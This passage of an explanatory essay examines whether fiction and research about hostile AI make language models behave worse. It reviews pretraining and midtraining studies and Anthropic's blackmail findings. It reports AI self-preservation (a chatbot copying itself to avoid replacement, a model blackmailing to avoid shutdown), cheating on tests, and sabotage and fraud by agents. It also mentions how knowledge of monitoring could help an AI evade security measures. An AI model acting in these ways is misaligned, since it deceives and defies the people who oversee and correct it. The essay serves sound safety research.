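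Some sceptics do answer the arguments themselves. Quanta Magazine examines a story Hinton told in a 2025 lecture, about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. Hinton concluded that it really didn't want anyone to shut it down. According to the magazine, the transcripts show that researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and had said that nothing else mattered. When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he gave the general argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on the story. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will make survival a subgoal of whatever people ask it to do.

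The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave like that. Someone sent for coffee doesn't begin by collecting resources and making sure nobody can stop them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks survival can't be a subgoal. In his view, only something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself, can care about anything.

Mitchell's reply is a reasonable objection to the claim that every intelligent system will seek power, although Claude Mythos 5 did look for money during its security exercise. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a machine could act to stay switched on without caring about it, as a chess program protects its king. The disagreement is about how goals work in minds and machines, and it would be the same without films about robots.

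This seems to be true of the expert debate more generally. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug.

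Koçak and colleagues analysed only what the guests said, so films could still have shaped the opinions that the guests later found arguments for. But anyone can check those arguments without knowing which films the guests had seen. For instance, researchers could test LeCun's prediction by having an AI try to manipulate a person who has an assistant, and counting how often the assistant stops the manipulation.

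## Can stories about hostile AI change how AI systems behave?

Films and novels also reach AI systems directly, as training data. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that includes fiction, film scripts and essays about AI risk. In later stages, called post-training, it learns to solve problems and act as a helpful assistant. If someone tells the model that it is an AI and that they are about to switch it off, one plausible way for it to continue is to act like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it.

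### What the hypothesis claims

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this possibility in 2025 under the name self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, define it as training data about misaligned AIs making the finished model less aligned. The hypothesis is that reading about treacherous AIs makes a model more likely to be treacherous. Merely learning how treachery works, as a model might learn about poisoning from detective novels, doesn't count. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* applies the hypothesis to fiction and suggests that models have generalised the familiar plot in which an AI's goals diverge from its creator's.

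The best evidence would come from training several models on data that differs only in its text about AI, and finding that they behave differently. The difference would have to persist after post-training and appear in realistic tasks. To attribute it to fiction, researchers would also have to vary the stories separately from the news reports and safety research.

Models can apply a description to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

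The cause of a behaviour is harder to find when nobody deliberately trained it into a model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examines a model that refused to be shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. The paper's method estimates which training passages most increased the likelihood of an answer. One of the top passages was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew talk to the computer HAL minutes before ignition, and one of them suspects that HAL is lonely. The scene may have contributed to the answer, but the model might have refused without it.

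The clearest real case involves research rather than fiction. Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had been trained on transcripts of the company's deception experiments. The company had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. Even so, Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

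### Changing what a model reads

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled study of the idea. They trained small models, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model's training data was ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most text about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots.

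The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to its developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The invented documents covered about two thirds of the situations. The rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results on the situations with matching documents after post-training, when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

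| What the model read about AI | Matching documents | No matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra bad AIs throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra bad AIs near the end only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Extra good AIs throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, lowering the rate by 36 points, and 25 points of that advantage remained after post-training. The benefit also extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. Removing text about AI helped less, and more than half of its advantage disappeared after post-training.

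The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random between two options scores 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% might mean only that the model was guessing more often. Guessing can't explain the 67%, which came from adding bad examples near the end of training. But a model trained on about ten times as many bad examples, spread throughout its training, behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove in post-training, but they have no clear explanation for the pattern.

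The models were also small, and they were tested on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the honest option may not be honest when it is working on a long task with real tools. The researchers could afford only one training run of each kind, and their post-training left out the training in reasoning that leading companies now use.

They also tested fiction separately, and it did much worse than the documents written for the test. One collection consisted of out-of-copyright books rewritten to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. Such books are mostly plot and scenery, so a small model may not learn much from them about designing its successor.

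### Do larger models behave the same way?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication on a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training that could hide the effect.

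On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Perhaps training on either kind makes a model more sensitive to the subject. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI concluded that the good examples had not meaningfully improved its model, though using more documents, or adding them earlier in training, might have worked better.

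In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 worked with a fictional company's email, learned that a man was about to shut it down, and sometimes threatened to reveal his affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so a model with email and other tools was in an unfamiliar situation and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

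Kutasov and colleagues thought the model had "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, so they generated stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm, and none involved blackmail. Training on a large collection of these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

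When Anthropic announced the findings, it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). But as Silicon Canals points out, the experiments did not isolate science fiction as the cause. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones, and good stories could improve a model's behavior regardless of what had made it misbehave.

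Stories also weren't the most efficient remedy. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens in which it faced temptations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues think explaining the reasons for good behaviour matters more than showing examples of it.

The two companies' results conflict less than they seem. OpenAI used another group's documents about AIs in general and then trained its model only to be more capable, while Anthropic wrote documents about the character it wanted and then added safety training. The blackmail test was also one of the few on which OpenAI's copy trained on good examples did clearly better than the copy trained on bad ones.

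### Stories without any AI

Fiction about people can affect a model as well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help turns rude, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

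A model can also pick up preferences that no character in a story states aloud. When the narration hinted through body language that a helper disliked spreadsheets, one model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, even though the helper always gave good advice about them.

Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant mostly learned to talk about bees. It also learned more from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical ones with ties to less famous universities. If the same pattern holds for ordinary fiction, HAL, who is courteous and useful for much of 2001: A Space Odyssey, may be a worse influence than an openly hostile character like the Terminator.

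The models were trained on these stories last, and the stories made up a far larger share of the training data than fiction does in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows how stories can affect models when conditions favour an effect. Filtering out stories about robot villains would not prevent any harm that comes from stories about human villains.

Fiction may also affect chatbots through their users, without any change to the model. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a manipulative chatbot set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot behaved as they expected.

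### Would an AI need the stories?

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that fictional AIs turn on people because it helps them achieve their goals, and that real ones might do so for the same reason. This is the instrumental convergence argument, and a model able to plan a complicated project could probably work it out without having read any stories.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* adds that post-training already shapes models' behavior more than pretraining does. For example, Claude generally behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though most fictional robots are nothing like that. The group expects training on hard problems to matter increasingly, and to teach models to treat rules as obstacles.

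It also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment that trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying Claude constantly cheated on its tasks, and another on documents saying it never did. The first version cheated more, but every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour greatly reduced the cheating. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a tendency they know about. It is weaker evidence about situations their training doesn't cover, and Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from such situations.

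In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these views. He doubts that training inevitably makes AI seek power, but he thinks stories of AI rebellion could shape a model's expectations of its own behaviour. He also thinks some AIs might want power as part of a personality absorbed from fiction, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. This is one of several strange things he says could go wrong. Another is that an AI might conclude it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

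Amodei also describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tests where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model seemed to decide it was a bad person and began misbehaving in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling the model that it could cheat on the tests because this helped the company understand them. The model apparently drew on an idea of what bad people are like, but its training had given it a reason to apply that idea to itself.

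A model's idea of itself could also change as it improves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most examples of present-day chatbots show them behaving well, while discussions of superintelligence focus on disaster. A model that came to see itself as a superintelligence might therefore draw on much worse examples, though nobody can test this directly yet.

Imitation also explains some failures better than others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Imitation explains the mislabelling less well, because few films about robot rebellions show it.

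### Removing stories or adding better ones

Developers could filter stories of hostile AI out of the training data, but a model that has never come across a deceptive AI may not recognise deception as a choice it should reject. In many of Tice's documents about good AIs, the AI considers the bad option and explains why it won't take it. After post-training, examples of good AIs also worked about equally well whether or not the researchers had filtered the rest of the text.

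There is a stronger case for filtering out practical details about how people monitor AI. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that an AI without this information would have to work out for itself how to get round security measures, and might reveal itself by making mistakes. Developers could also keep the stories but label them as good or bad, so that the model learns which kind to follow.

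Anthropic has chosen to add training material. It has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. Amodei compares the constitution to the fictional role models a child reads about. Kutasov and colleagues warn that these methods don't replace good post-training and wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Novelists do not have to stop writing about evil machines. The AI Futures Project compares asking them to stop to sitting in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything anyone has ever written and begging people not to mention Death Valley, when it would be better to fix the car.

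### Stories like *The Matrix*

None of these experiments tested stories about AI enslaving or pacifying people separately from other AI stories. Tice's questions cover deception, flattery, seeking power and avoiding shutdown, but the results don't show whether reading about humans in pods makes a model more willing to lie to people to keep them content. To find out, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different kinds of story: ones in which an AI kills people, keeps them happy in a false world, or tells them an upsetting truth. They could then measure how often each model deceives users to spare their feelings.

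The findings about helpful characters suggest that "With Folded Hands ..." might be a more worrying example than *The Matrix*. Its humanoids drug people who are unhappy, but they are also polite, attentive and eager to serve. Agent Smith is rude to almost everyone and has little in common with a chatbot.
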